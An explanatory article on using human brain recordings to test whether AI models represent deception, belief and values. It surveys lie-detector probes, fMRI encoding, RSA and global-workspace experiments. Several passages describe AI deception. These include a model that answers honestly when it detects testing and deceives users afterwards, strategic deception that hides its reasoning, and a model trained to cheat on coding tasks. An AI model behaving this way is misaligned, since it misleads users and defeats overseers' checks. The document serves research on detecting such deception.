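# Using human brain recordings to test whether AI models represent deception, goals and values

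## Brain recordings, model activations and the proposal to compare them

Several researchers have proposed using recordings of human brain activity to check whether an artificial neural network represents concepts that matter for AI safety, such as deception, belief, goals and values. These networks are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. While a model runs, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, all of which can be recorded by whoever runs it. Some safety researchers hope to interpret these numbers directly, because a model's answers might not reveal that it is misleading its users.

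Their usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property, such as true or false, from activations. Probes for deception already do well by some measures. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a falsification probe. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen falsified transcript above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Detection was weaker under realistic conditions. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The activations also came from a single model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processing transcripts produced by Gemini agents. The probe therefore detected something about falsification in text that GLM was processing, which may differ from the state of a model that is itself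 falsifying.

It is hard to establish exactly what a probe has detected. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies and deception on material that separates truth from features that usually accompany it. In one test, the user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, is given in round brackets, while the wrong one, 11, follows the formatting instruction. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes did worse than chance on this test, tending to rate the wrong answer as the truthful one. The remaining probe failed a different test completely. Obedience to the instruction was a confound, something that varies together with the concept under test and could produce the result by itself. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that broke the link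 between truth and obedience, and it passed all their tests. However, they had designed its training data with the tested confounds in mind, and they expect that others remain.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a general form of this problem. If every training example comes from a setting where the model is expected to answer truthfully, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so researchers cannot tell from the data which of the two the probe has learned to detect.

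In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack test cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To distinguish this from a trained reflex, or from playing a character on request, a researcher has to make claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which are themselves in doubt.

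People are easier to study in this respect because an experimenter can ask a cooperative volunteer what she believes and can instruct her to lie. The proposal is therefore to give people and a model the same material, such as a list of true and false statements, and record the people's brain activity and the model's activations. Researchers would then test whether the pattern that marks a concept in one corresponds to the pattern that marks it in the other.

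The blog post *Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1* applies this idea to truth. It proposes running contrast-consistent search on brain scans. This method uses pairs of a statement and its negation to find truth-like directions in language models. The post credits many of its ideas to Milan Cvitkovic, who made a wider case for brain research in *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*.

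Brain-model comparisons are common for language in general. *Brain–Language Model Alignment* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies from 2023 to 2025. But very few comparisons cover deception, goals or values. Many of the aspects of human cognition most relevant to AI safety are also poorly characterised, according to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. Papers in this area often call the correspondence they measure "brain alignment" or "representational alignment". "Brain-model similarity" is less confusing, since "AI alignment" already means making AI systems pursue what people intend.

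### What a brain recording measures

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Electrophysiology records this activity from the scalp, the surface of the brain or single cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the change in blood oxygen as oxygen-rich blood flows to active tissue over the following seconds. It measures this change in thousands of small cubes, called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

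| Method | What it detects | Typical detail in space | Typical detail in time | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen | 2–3 mm | Seconds | Volunteers |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage on the scalp | Several centimetres | Milliseconds | Volunteers |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields outside the head | About a centimetre at best | Milliseconds | Volunteers |
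| ECoG (electrocorticography) | Voltage on the surface of the cortex | Several millimetres | Milliseconds | Patients |
| Microelectrodes | Pulses of individual neurons | One cell | Under a millisecond | Patients |

*Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that a typical whole-brain fMRI scan takes 1 to 4 seconds. People speak roughly three words a second, so a two-second scan combines the responses to about six words. The blood response also peaks about five seconds after the brain activity. fMRI can show which regions respond while someone tells a lie, but it can hardly show the order in which the person recalls the truth, suppresses it and composes the lie. EEG and MEG could follow that sequence, but they give only a rough idea of where in the brain it happens.

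Electrodes inside the skull avoid much of this trade-off, but surgeons place them only in patients, most often people with severe epilepsy whose doctors are looking for the source of the seizures. The doctors choose the sites, so researchers get data from a particular region only if a patient's treatment requires an electrode there. Researchers studying language can't use animal recordings instead.

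Brain-recording datasets are small by the standards of machine learning. The Natural Scenes Dataset, one of the larger fMRI collections, covers eight people who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. A widely used language dataset from Pereira and colleagues (2018) has a few hundred sentences and fewer than ten readers in each of its sentence experiments. Single-neuron studies often include only ten or twenty patients and a few hundred cells. By contrast, one of the training sets for the AI model probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested contains 129,776 responses. A general-purpose brain dataset with a few hundred sentences may also include hardly any that involve a lie.

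### From a sentence to activations

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms each token's list separately. The layer adds the results of both operations to that token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

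*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, for most of its experiments. The model has 26 layers and keeps 2,304 numbers per token at each layer, so a 20-token sentence yields about 1.2 million activations. Researchers usually analyze one layer at a time, and often a single token.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) transplanted activations to find where a model represents whether a statement is true. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and saved its activations. Then they gave it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced the activation at one layer and token with the saved one, and checked whether the model's answer shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this across layers and tokens. Swaps had an effect at the city's name and at the position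 where the model produces its answer, as one would expect, but also at the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark took this to be where the model stores whether the whole statement is true, and they read its activations from there.

### Probes and concept directions

A list of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space with 2,304 axes. If true statements tend to fall in one part of that space and false ones in another, the line from one cloud to the other is a concept direction, a direction along which inputs differ according to one concept. Marks and Tegmark found theirs by subtraction:

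$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the mean activation over the true statements and $\mu^{-}$ the mean over the false ones. With only two numbers per activation, if the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (−1, 1), the direction is (4, 0): the second number is the same in both groups and drops out. To score a new statement with activation $x$, the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$:

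$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} x)$$

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) applies the same recipe to deception, starting from the mean activation of deceptive examples.

The subtraction removes only what the two sets share. If the lies in a training set are longer than the honest answers, the direction will reflect length as well as deception. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they subtract the average brain image for honest answers from the average for lies. Lying tends to take more effort, so the resulting image also reflects effort.

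Many probes instead use logistic regression, which searches for the direction that best separates the two sets. Marks and Tegmark point out that this can differ from the direction along which the model represents the concept. When another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, regression tilts the probe to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted probe may classify very well but poorly reflect how the model represents truth.

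It is unsettled whether models represent deception along a single direction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compared four possibilities in Google's Gemma 3 models: one direction, a subspace of several dimensions, a cone formed by blending several directions, or a proxy for what Kumar calls computational entropy. Ordinary probes were fragile. Probes trained on a wider range of writing styles averaged an AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. High accuracy is promising for detection but doesn't by itself show which property a probe measures.

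A brain recording also yields lists of numbers, one number per voxel or electrode. But a given voxel has no counterpart among the model's 2,304 numbers, so researchers can't directly measure the angle between a direction in the brain data and a direction in the model. They have to fit a mapping from one system to the other or compare something both have, such as which inputs produce similar responses within each system.

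### Presence, arrangement and use

A reported match between a brain and a model may mean that both contain the same information, that they arrange it similarly, or that they use it similarly. Writers on the subject often do not distinguish between these findings.

A probe that works on examples outside its training set shows that the information it reads is present in the model's activations. Neuroscientists do the same for brain activity with decoding models, which Oota and colleagues define as models that reconstruct or classify what a person saw or heard from that activity. The presence of information is weak evidence of what a system represents. The activity in a reader's retina carries every word of a false statement, but nobody would conclude that the eye represents the statement as false. Researchers keep probes simple partly for this reason, since a simple classifier can find only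 what the network has already separated out. Even then, *Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1* argues that readable truth information doesn't establish that a model believes anything, because it is unclear whether and how the model uses that information.

A brain and a model can distinguish the same concepts but arrange them differently, with different concepts close together. For example, a classifier might be able to pick out white lies, frauds and honest mistakes in both people's brain activity and a model's activations, even though white lies are closer to frauds in the brain and closer to honest mistakes in the model. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a large literature that measures how similar the internal representations of two systems are, typically by presenting the same stimuli to both. Human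 representations can also be inferred from behaviour instead of brain scans, as in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025), which compares them with concept-specific neurons in language models.

Some brain regions may follow the wording of a sentence more than its meaning, so researchers must also choose which regions to compare with a model. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, therefore measured how consistently each region responds to the same concept when the input format changes, and related that consistency to brain-model similarity. Similarly arranged representations also do not reliably accompany similar performance. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite object-recognition models that do better at their task but often match human similarity judgments less well.

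To establish use, researchers have to interfere with the system. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models settle on the language they write in, gives the standard operations. One adds the direction $d$ to an activation $h$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two conditions along $d$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha \Delta d$$

The other removes the component along $d$, measured from a reference point $\mu$, and leaves everything at right angles to it untouched:

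$$h' = h - \left((h-\mu)^{\top} d\right) d$$

If shifting a model's activations along the direction for a concept changes the output in the way expected for that concept, and random directions of the same length have no such effect, the model was probably using that direction. Marks and Tegmark intervened on activations this way and got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions found by subtracting means affected the output more than those found by logistic regression. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) corroborates this result.

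A probe can also read information perfectly from a model's activations when the model makes little use of it. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe told the two kinds apart perfectly. The researchers then added the mean-difference direction to the activations, hoping the model would decline to answer questions about places that don't exist. Instead, it declined less often and made up more answers. The direction that promoted refusals was almost at right angles to the directions that detected invented names. The study's models were small, with none above 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

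Such tests are scarce in humans. Researchers can stimulate the cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull, or with current through a patient's electrodes, but neither method lets them change activity along one chosen pattern without affecting the rest. *Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1* describes perturbing the relevant neural mechanisms as the ideal way to check whether they play a causal role in belief, but acknowledges that the methods for doing so are still relatively imprecise. An experiment that only records brain activity can compare whether information is present in the brain and in a model, and how each arranges it, but can't establish whether the brain uses it.

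## The argument for checking AI concepts against human brains

Joseph Emerson gives the fullest version of the argument in *Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1*. Its core, which he takes from Milan Cvitkovic, is that researchers have to define an operation familiar from human thought before they can find out whether a model performs it, and that the best way to check the definition is to test it in humans.

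The argument starts from the premise that deception and belief are concepts taken from human minds. A system's behaviour doesn't settle whether it has beliefs or deceives anyone, so a definition of either has to refer to processes inside the system. Researchers should check that definition in people, because people are the one case where they know the concept applies. For the same reason, they should not trust a detection method on AI if it fails on people. Each step has met objections, some from Emerson himself.

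### Concepts taken from human minds

A lie is a claim that the speaker believes is false, so calling a chatbot's wrong answer a lie implies that the chatbot believed the answer was false. Emerson worries that people apply such words to AI systems too freely. He argues that theories in cognitive science are not yet specific enough to determine whether a model has beliefs like a person's.

One objection is that advanced AI may think in ways that have no human counterpart. Emerson considers this quite possible, and says it would be a reason for more caution about describing AI in human terms. If models have nothing like beliefs, it is unclear whether deception is a coherent way to think about the danger. This is a good defence of the research, but it is less reassuring about the detector the research is supposed to produce. A detector validated on people would have nothing to find in such a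 model, which could still mislead its users in some other way.

There is a similar dispute about values. In an online discussion about neuroscience and AI alignment, one participant argued that somebody will have to translate human values into whatever an AI system has in their place, so researchers need an account of values that covers both brains and machines. Another wanted only to find the structures in an AI system that work like values and steer them according to people's preferences. He thought that requiring the account to fit the brain as well would make the job harder than necessary. The first participant replied that steering might work if alignment turns out to be easy, but that an AI system might not have values anywhere near human ones.

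Some proposals go beyond checking concepts. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, which records a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, includes the idea of inferring "value spaces" from an extremely large collection of brain recordings and using them to steer models.

### Whether behaviour is enough

A model that answers a question falsely after answering it correctly in another context may be lying, but Emerson points out that it may also have misunderstood the task. Or the process that produces its answer may lack access to information that a probe found elsewhere in the network. The output is the same in all three cases.

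Developers could avoid the problem by requiring AI systems to be truthful instead of honest. Honest statements match the speaker's beliefs, while truthful statements only have to match the facts, which an outsider can check without looking inside the system. Emerson sees some value in this as a near-term approach. However, people may be unable to check the statements of more capable systems, and true statements can also deceive. For example, a seller can mislead a buyer by saying that a car passed its last inspection without mentioning that the inspection was four years ago.

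Emerson later doubted whether researchers need a human-derived definition. In a comment on Cvitkovic's post, he considered defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which makes no claim about the deceiver's beliefs or intentions. Researchers could then look for the internal operations that lead to the behaviour and change them, without asking whether the same operations occur in a human liar.

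His example is a language model that can answer certain questions correctly but gives false answers in some contexts. The model might be lying in the human sense, or the context might have led it to play a character who gives false answers, which wouldn't require it to have any beliefs or intentions on the subject. A definition validated on human liars would pick out only the first case, although both mislead the user. Emerson wrote that he wasn't sure how convinced he was by this.

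The example shows that a detector for human-like lying would miss some harmful falsehoods. But researchers can apply the behavioural definition only where they can observe the behaviour and recognise it as misleading. A model that can detect when it is being tested could answer honestly during the test and deceive people afterwards. Researchers worried about that possibility still need a way to identify deception from the model's internal workings, and they need to know that what they have identified is deception.

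### Checking a definition in people

In the simplest version of the check, an experimenter looks for a pattern of brain activity that differs between statements a volunteer accepts and statements he rejects. She then asks him to lie about some of them. If the pattern marks belief, it should still match what he believes when he lies.

Emerson worries most about the experiment's reliance on language, since the experimenter learns what the volunteer thinks by asking him. People form many beliefs without words, and some may be hard to state precisely. Emerson cites patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain surgically cut. These patients often cannot put into words something that only one half has registered, yet they can act on it. A definition tested only against verbal reports might miss such beliefs. Emerson responds that the experiment could still show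 how the brain evaluates a sentence against what the person believes. He adds that methods for finding beliefs in language models through written statements have the same limitation.

The approach may also be limited by how much neuroscientists know about the human brain. The Transmitter lists simulating other minds in order to cooperate among the abilities that researchers have yet to characterise well. A liar needs much the same ability, since a lie works only if the liar correctly anticipates how the listener will interpret it. Another commenter on Cvitkovic's post wrote that the field needs theories and insights from neuroscience as well as better instruments. Without those theories and insights, a large set of recordings could confirm that brain activity differs between lying and honesty but not show which differences matter.

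A deeper objection is that deception may not correspond to any single internal pattern, in a brain or a model. "The model is deceiving the user" is an intentional description, which explains behaviour through beliefs and aims. Some researchers who study deception detectors argue that nobody yet knows how to translate reliably between descriptions like this and algorithmic ones, which describe how the model works, such as "this layer adds these numbers to the activations". The correspondence is sometimes simple. For example, some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, so researchers can measure a quantity that corresponds to "the model has decided to refuse". But a model might represent the same belief in several overlapping forms, or build a complex state like deception out of simpler ones.

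In the worst case, an intention to deceive has no specific representation to read. A chess program that searches through possible moves can prefer one move to another, but that preference comes from the search as a whole, not from any single fact about the algorithm. If an intention to deceive arises in a similar way, comparing one brain pattern with one concept direction would be the wrong experiment.

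These researchers suggest breaking strategic deception into abilities that are easier to study separately. A strategic deceiver needs some model of the world and of itself, an idea of what the user thinks, and a goal that persists over time. It may also need to hide its reasoning. This approach suits brain research fairly well, since psychologists already have experiments on how people work out what someone else believes. But finding all these abilities in a system would not show that it is deceiving anyone, since a good teacher also models what her students think and pursues a goal over months.

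### When a method fails on people

Emerson's other reason for studying people is to test the methods themselves. Safety researchers may one day want to rely on a lie detector for AI systems far more capable than the ones they developed it on. They can't test it on those systems in advance, but humans are an existing example of general intelligence, so he proposes trying contrast-consistent search on brain scans.

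If a simple linear classifier cannot read truth from human brain activity, researchers might become less confident that such classifiers will keep working on future AI models. If volunteers can hide what they believe by thinking of something else, an advanced AI system might be able to do something similar. And if a method that relies on written statements can also find beliefs people acquired without language, researchers would have more reason to expect it to work on AI systems whose knowledge isn't closely tied to words.

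A method's failure on human brain data is hard to interpret, though, because fMRI scans are far coarser than recordings of a model, whose developers can record every activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like. A method could fail on the brain data because the scanner blurred the relevant pattern, and still work on a model. Before counting such a failure against the method, researchers would have to show that the recordings contained the information, for example by decoding it with an ordinary classifier trained on labelled answers.

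If a method separates lies from honest errors in people, on material that controls for effort and wording, it has at least once detected something more specific than those confounds. It may still fail on a model that deceives differently from how people do. A well-controlled test on models can also be better evidence than an imprecise one on brains, so requiring a method to pass on people before anyone trusts it on AI seems too strong to me as a general rule.

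Participants in the 2023 workshop expected the neurotechnologies that could help AI alignment most to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop, and they worried that the hardware might arrive after very capable AI. This concern applies more to new implants than to experiments with existing scanners. According to the workshop write-up, methods that measure activity across the whole brain already produce useful results.

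### From predicting brain activity to representing a concept

The argument so far supports testing definitions and methods on people. Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea wants to use brain-model similarity itself as evidence. The title of Cirstea's short 2024 workshop talk, *Validating / finding alignment-relevant concepts using neural data*, covers both checking existing concepts and discovering new ones.

Cirstea gave a fuller argument in an online discussion. Researchers would gather evidence, including from brain-model comparisons, that models represent human-like concepts and values well. They would also look for reasons to think that models have less access to the concepts they need for deceptive strategies, and could reduce that access further by removing those concepts. Some experiments suggest that fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a purpose, favours strategies that use concepts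 the model can already access easily. Together, these points would make it more likely that training produces a model that acts on human values than one that pretends to.

The brain studies that Cirstea offered as examples did not persuade one commenter. In the commenter's view, they showed that researchers can partly predict brain activity from a language model's activations, but the argument needs evidence that a model represents a particular concept really well and that the concept matters for AI alignment. The commenter would be interested if the fit were good enough to reconstruct the brain's activity from the model's, or the reverse, without losing any function, but no study comes close to that.

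Cirstea largely accepted the point about relevance. Cirstea had meant the papers as examples of method, and mentioned other work on emotion and a project on moral reasoning that were closer to the concepts in question. The objection still seems right for most of the existing evidence. A model could predict activity in language regions because it tracks grammar and word meaning, and could do so just as well without any representation of honesty.

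### The level at which a brain and a model could match

Saying that a model does what the brain does can mean very different things. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. In a review of what neuroscience can offer AI interpretability, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate these levels with a cash register and then apply them to deception.

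| Level | A cash register | Questions about deception |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what the system does | It adds up prices | What counts as deception, and which inputs and internal states lead to it? |
| Algorithmic: which representations and steps it uses | Decimal digits, added from the right, with carrying | How does the system represent the truth and the intention to deceive, and how do the two combine into an answer? |
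| Implementation: which physical parts carry out the steps | Gears or silicon circuits | Which parts are involved, and does the system keep them together or spread them out? |

At the computational level, a person and a model match if both mislead others under the same circumstances. Researchers can test this from behaviour alone, for example by varying what each stands to gain from a false answer. He and colleagues consider this level relatively neglected in AI research, where most studies have examined models' internal parts without analysing this level first.

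AI models and brains are unlikely to match closely at the level of implementation, because an artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, while a living neuron takes part in complex chemical exchanges. The remaining level is the algorithmic one. Emerson also aims for a description at this level because it could apply to systems with very different hardware.

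Recordings cover only part of that level. They can show whether a person's brain and a model group the same statements together, which is a fact about representations. They provide much less evidence about the order of the steps, so the same similarity score could fit a liar who recalls the truth and then alters it, or one who prepared a false story and never thinks of the truth when asked.

The levels are also less distinct in practice than in the table. He and colleagues give the example of image-recognition networks that identify objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. One could say that the networks and people both recognise objects but use different algorithms, or equally that they do different things, since the networks in effect classify textures. Similarly, if a model gives false answers because its training rewarded pleasing the user, a researcher might describe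 it as deceiving by an unusual method or as doing something other than deceiving.

A correct description of one system may not apply to another. He et al. point to small neural circuits in which very different patterns of connection produce the same function, and to single circuits whose function changes with the chemical context. A model might also use one algorithm for concealing a mistake and another for bluffing in a game. We could then infer little about how it conceals mistakes from evidence that its bluffing resembles a person's.

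The *Neuro-Alignment Gauge*, a 2026 Foresight Institute project, aims to turn comparisons of AI and human representations into a safety benchmark. Ninon Lizé Masclef, a fellow at the institute, describes a plan to train a large model that decodes brain activity and to treat it as "biological ground truth". The benchmark would measure the "cognitive distance" between an AI system and human imagination by comparing how their representations are arranged.

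The project is about visual imagery, so a short distance would reveal little about honesty or goals. Closeness to a human brain also may not make a system safe. The Transmitter warns against assuming that everything about humans is inherently safe, and suggests emulating only the behaviours and computations that are useful for safety. Humans lie, and an AI system that represented lies exactly as people do might be easier to understand but no more honest.

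### Comparing a model with a theory of the brain

Researchers can also compare a model with a theory about the brain, without recording brain activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with models made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared "global workspace" that many of these processors can read. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues note that the theory has competitors. They take no position on whether language models have experiences, and ask only whether some of a model's representations play a similar role.

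They began with representations that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to one token's activation would affect the final layer, at that token and at all later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \left\langle \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_{\ell,t}} \right\rangle_{s \geq t}$$

Here $x_{\ell,t}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $z_s$ is the final-layer activation of the same token or a later one, and the angle brackets denote the average over tokens and prompts. Gurnee and colleagues read an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every word or part of a word. The averaging removes effects that occur only in one prompt, so the highest-scoring words are the ones that the activation makes the model more likely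 to say, now or later, across many contexts. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the set of activations that can be made by combining the directions for a few words the J-space.

The researchers then intervened on the J-space to test what it does. In one experiment, they replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named French as the language of the passage and the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the text, it still wrote in Spanish. The replacement changed what the model could report and reason about, but not its automatic text prediction.

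*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes this kind of swap as still a dream for neuroscientists. Dehaene and Naccache developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, so they are experts but hardly neutral. They welcome the parallels between the model and the brain, and also list differences.

The most important evidence for the theory in brain recordings is "ignition". About a quarter of a second after a stimulus that a person consciously notices, activity suddenly strengthens and spreads across much of the brain. After a stimulus too weak to notice, activity stays local and soon dies away. Dehaene and Naccache proposed looking for a similar threshold in a model by showing it an image at increasing contrast. If the model has one, the J-space should switch on abruptly, while activity in earlier layers should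 rise smoothly. Gurnee and colleagues later added a related analysis with ambiguous inputs. Early layers represented the ambiguity, and the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated in the model.

The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Many of the 25 overlapped, however, and further analysis put the number of coherent ideas at around six. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops between regions, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The text the model produces does become part of its input, which creates a loop of sorts.

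The researchers could alter the representations and watch what changed, so this comparison provides evidence about how the model uses them. But it compares the model only with general features of a theory. Nobody gave people and Claude the same prompts and compared the J-space with brain activity. Even a perfect match with the theory would not show whether a model represents deception as people do, because the theory concerns how information becomes available, regardless of what the information is about.

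Gurnee and colleagues looked for deception in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The team gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and read the J-space at the start of its answers. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high, but were almost absent in a comparison model without that training. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as a representation of deceptive intent.

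However, the words were already prominent when the model had been trained only on synthetic documents about cheating and had not yet practised it through reinforcement learning. They could therefore reflect an intention or just a subject that the documents had made salient. Global workspace theory helped the researchers decide where to look, but distinguishing between these two explanations requires a test specific to deception.

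## How similarity between a brain and a model is measured

Voxels have no direct counterparts among a model's activations, so researchers compare a brain and a model using a score calculated from recordings of both. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, a researcher chooses the material, the two systems, what to measure in each, how to process the measurements, and which function turns them into a score. The common functions ignore different properties of the data, so they can give very different results for the same brain and model.

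Of the 25 recent fMRI studies that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, 22 measured similarity with an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from an AI model's activations. The main alternative is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares which pairs of inputs the brain and the AI model each treat as alike or different.

### Encoding models

A tutorial, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, treats each set of features as a hypothesis about what some part of the brain represents. The features can be anything researchers calculate from the material, such as the amount of motion in each part of a video. When the features are a language model's activations, the hypothesis is that a brain region carries some of the same information.

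After volunteers listen to stories in a scanner, researchers run a transcript through the model, save the activations at one layer and match them in time to the scans. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) describes an open-source library for doing this. Because each scan covers several words, researchers have to combine the activations for the tokens that fall within it. They can add them up, average them, apply a smoothing filter or keep only the last token's activations. Binhuraib and colleagues tried all four methods on three story datasets with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Keeping only the last token consistently gave the lowest scores.

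Researchers also have to allow for the slow blood response. They could assume a fixed delay, but the delay varies across the brain. Instead, they usually give the regression the current activations together with copies from the preceding scans:

$$H_t = [h_t, h_{t-1}, \ldots, h_{t-k}]$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of combined activations for scan $t$, and $k$ is the number of delayed copies. With a scan every two seconds, four copies reach back eight seconds. The regression can then estimate how strongly each voxel responds at each delay. In tests by Binhuraib and colleagues, scores rose as they added copies and levelled off at around 9 to 12 seconds for two datasets and somewhat sooner for the third.

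The next step is to find weights for each voxel that predict its activity from the activations. There are often too many weights for the amount of data. One of the three datasets, from LeBel and colleagues, has about 320 minutes of training stories per person, or roughly 9,600 scans. A layer of Gemma 2-2B has 2,304 activations, so with four delayed copies of each, the regression has 11,520 weights per voxel. With more weights than scans, an ordinary regression could fit the training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predict new data badly.

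Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights:

$$\hat{w}_v = \arg\min_{w} \; \sum_t \left(y_{v,t} - H_t w\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $y_{v,t}$ is the activity of voxel $v$ at scan $t$, and $w$ is the list of weights. The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the recorded activity, the second measures how large the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink, and the regression relies less on small coincidences in the training data. With a single activation, setting $\lambda$ equal to the sum of its squared values halves the weight.

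Researchers choose $\lambda$ by trying many values on the training data. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes an example with 165 recorded sounds. The researchers repeatedly split these into 83 for training and 82 for testing. Within the training set, they left out one sound at a time, predicted the response to it from the other 82, and repeated this for 81 values of $\lambda$. For each voxel, they kept the value with the smallest average error, without using the test sounds.

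Finally, the researchers use the fitted weights to predict brain activity that the regression has never seen, and correlate the predictions with the recording:

$$r_v = \mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}_v, y_v)$$

A region's brain score is usually the average or median of $r_v$ over its voxels. When the stimuli are stories, the held-out data should be a whole story or an unbroken stretch of one, because neighbouring scans resemble each other.

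Binhuraib and colleagues used this procedure to compare several kinds of features in the brain's language network. Activations from language models scored higher than word rate, activations from speech models, and lists of numbers that represent each word regardless of context. The best layer depended on the brain region. In GPT-2 small, the earliest layer best predicted activity in the auditory cortex, while layer 6 of 12 did best in the language network.

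### The noise ceiling

No model could reach a brain score of 1, so a score of 0.3 may not be as low as it sounds. If a volunteer hears the same story twice, the two recordings differ because of scanner noise, wandering attention and small head movements. A model that receives only the words cannot predict these differences. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score any model could reach on a given set of recordings.

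One way to estimate it is to split the recordings in half and check how well the halves agree. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* reports doing this with randomly chosen halves of the participants, 100 times over. Each half contains less data than the full set and is therefore noisier, so researchers correct the correlation between the halves, $r_{half}$, with the Spearman-Brown formula and take the square root:

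$$c = \sqrt{\frac{2\,r_{half}}{1 + r_{half}}}$$

Researchers take the square root because both recordings in a comparison contain noise. A perfect model's predictions would contain none, so they would correlate more strongly with a recording than a second recording would.

If the halves correlate at 0.22, the ceiling is about 0.60. Researchers would then divide a raw brain score of 0.30 by 0.60 and report a normalised score of 0.50. The share of variance explained is the square of a correlation, so the model accounts for about a quarter of the predictable variation, not half.

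*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots the noise ceiling alongside the raw scores instead of dividing by it, so readers can see how noisy the recordings were.

### Decoding

In decoding, researchers instead fit a regression that predicts the model's activations from the voxels, and again test it on held-out data. To work out which statement a volunteer heard, they can compare the predicted activations with the model's actual activations for each candidate statement and choose the closest match. They can also decode something simpler, such as whether the statement was a lie, or its score along a model's deception direction.

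Encoding and decoding can give different results for the same data. Suppose a model has one activation that tracks whether a speaker intends to deceive and another that tracks whether the statement is false, while a brain region responds only to the intent. Encoding would predict the region's activity well from the model's activations. Decoding would recover the intent activation from the region's activity but would do badly on falsity, because the region responds the same way to a sincere statement whether it is true or mistaken. A high encoding score with a low decoding score can therefore mean that the model carries information the region lacks, or that the region has this information but the scanner missed it.

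### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares distances within the brain with distances within the model, so it doesn't require fitting a mapping between the two. According to *Representational geometry*, fitting a mapping usually takes a separate set of data. Another tutorial, *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, likens RSA to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, whose districts could have a similar arrangement even though the cities differ greatly in size.

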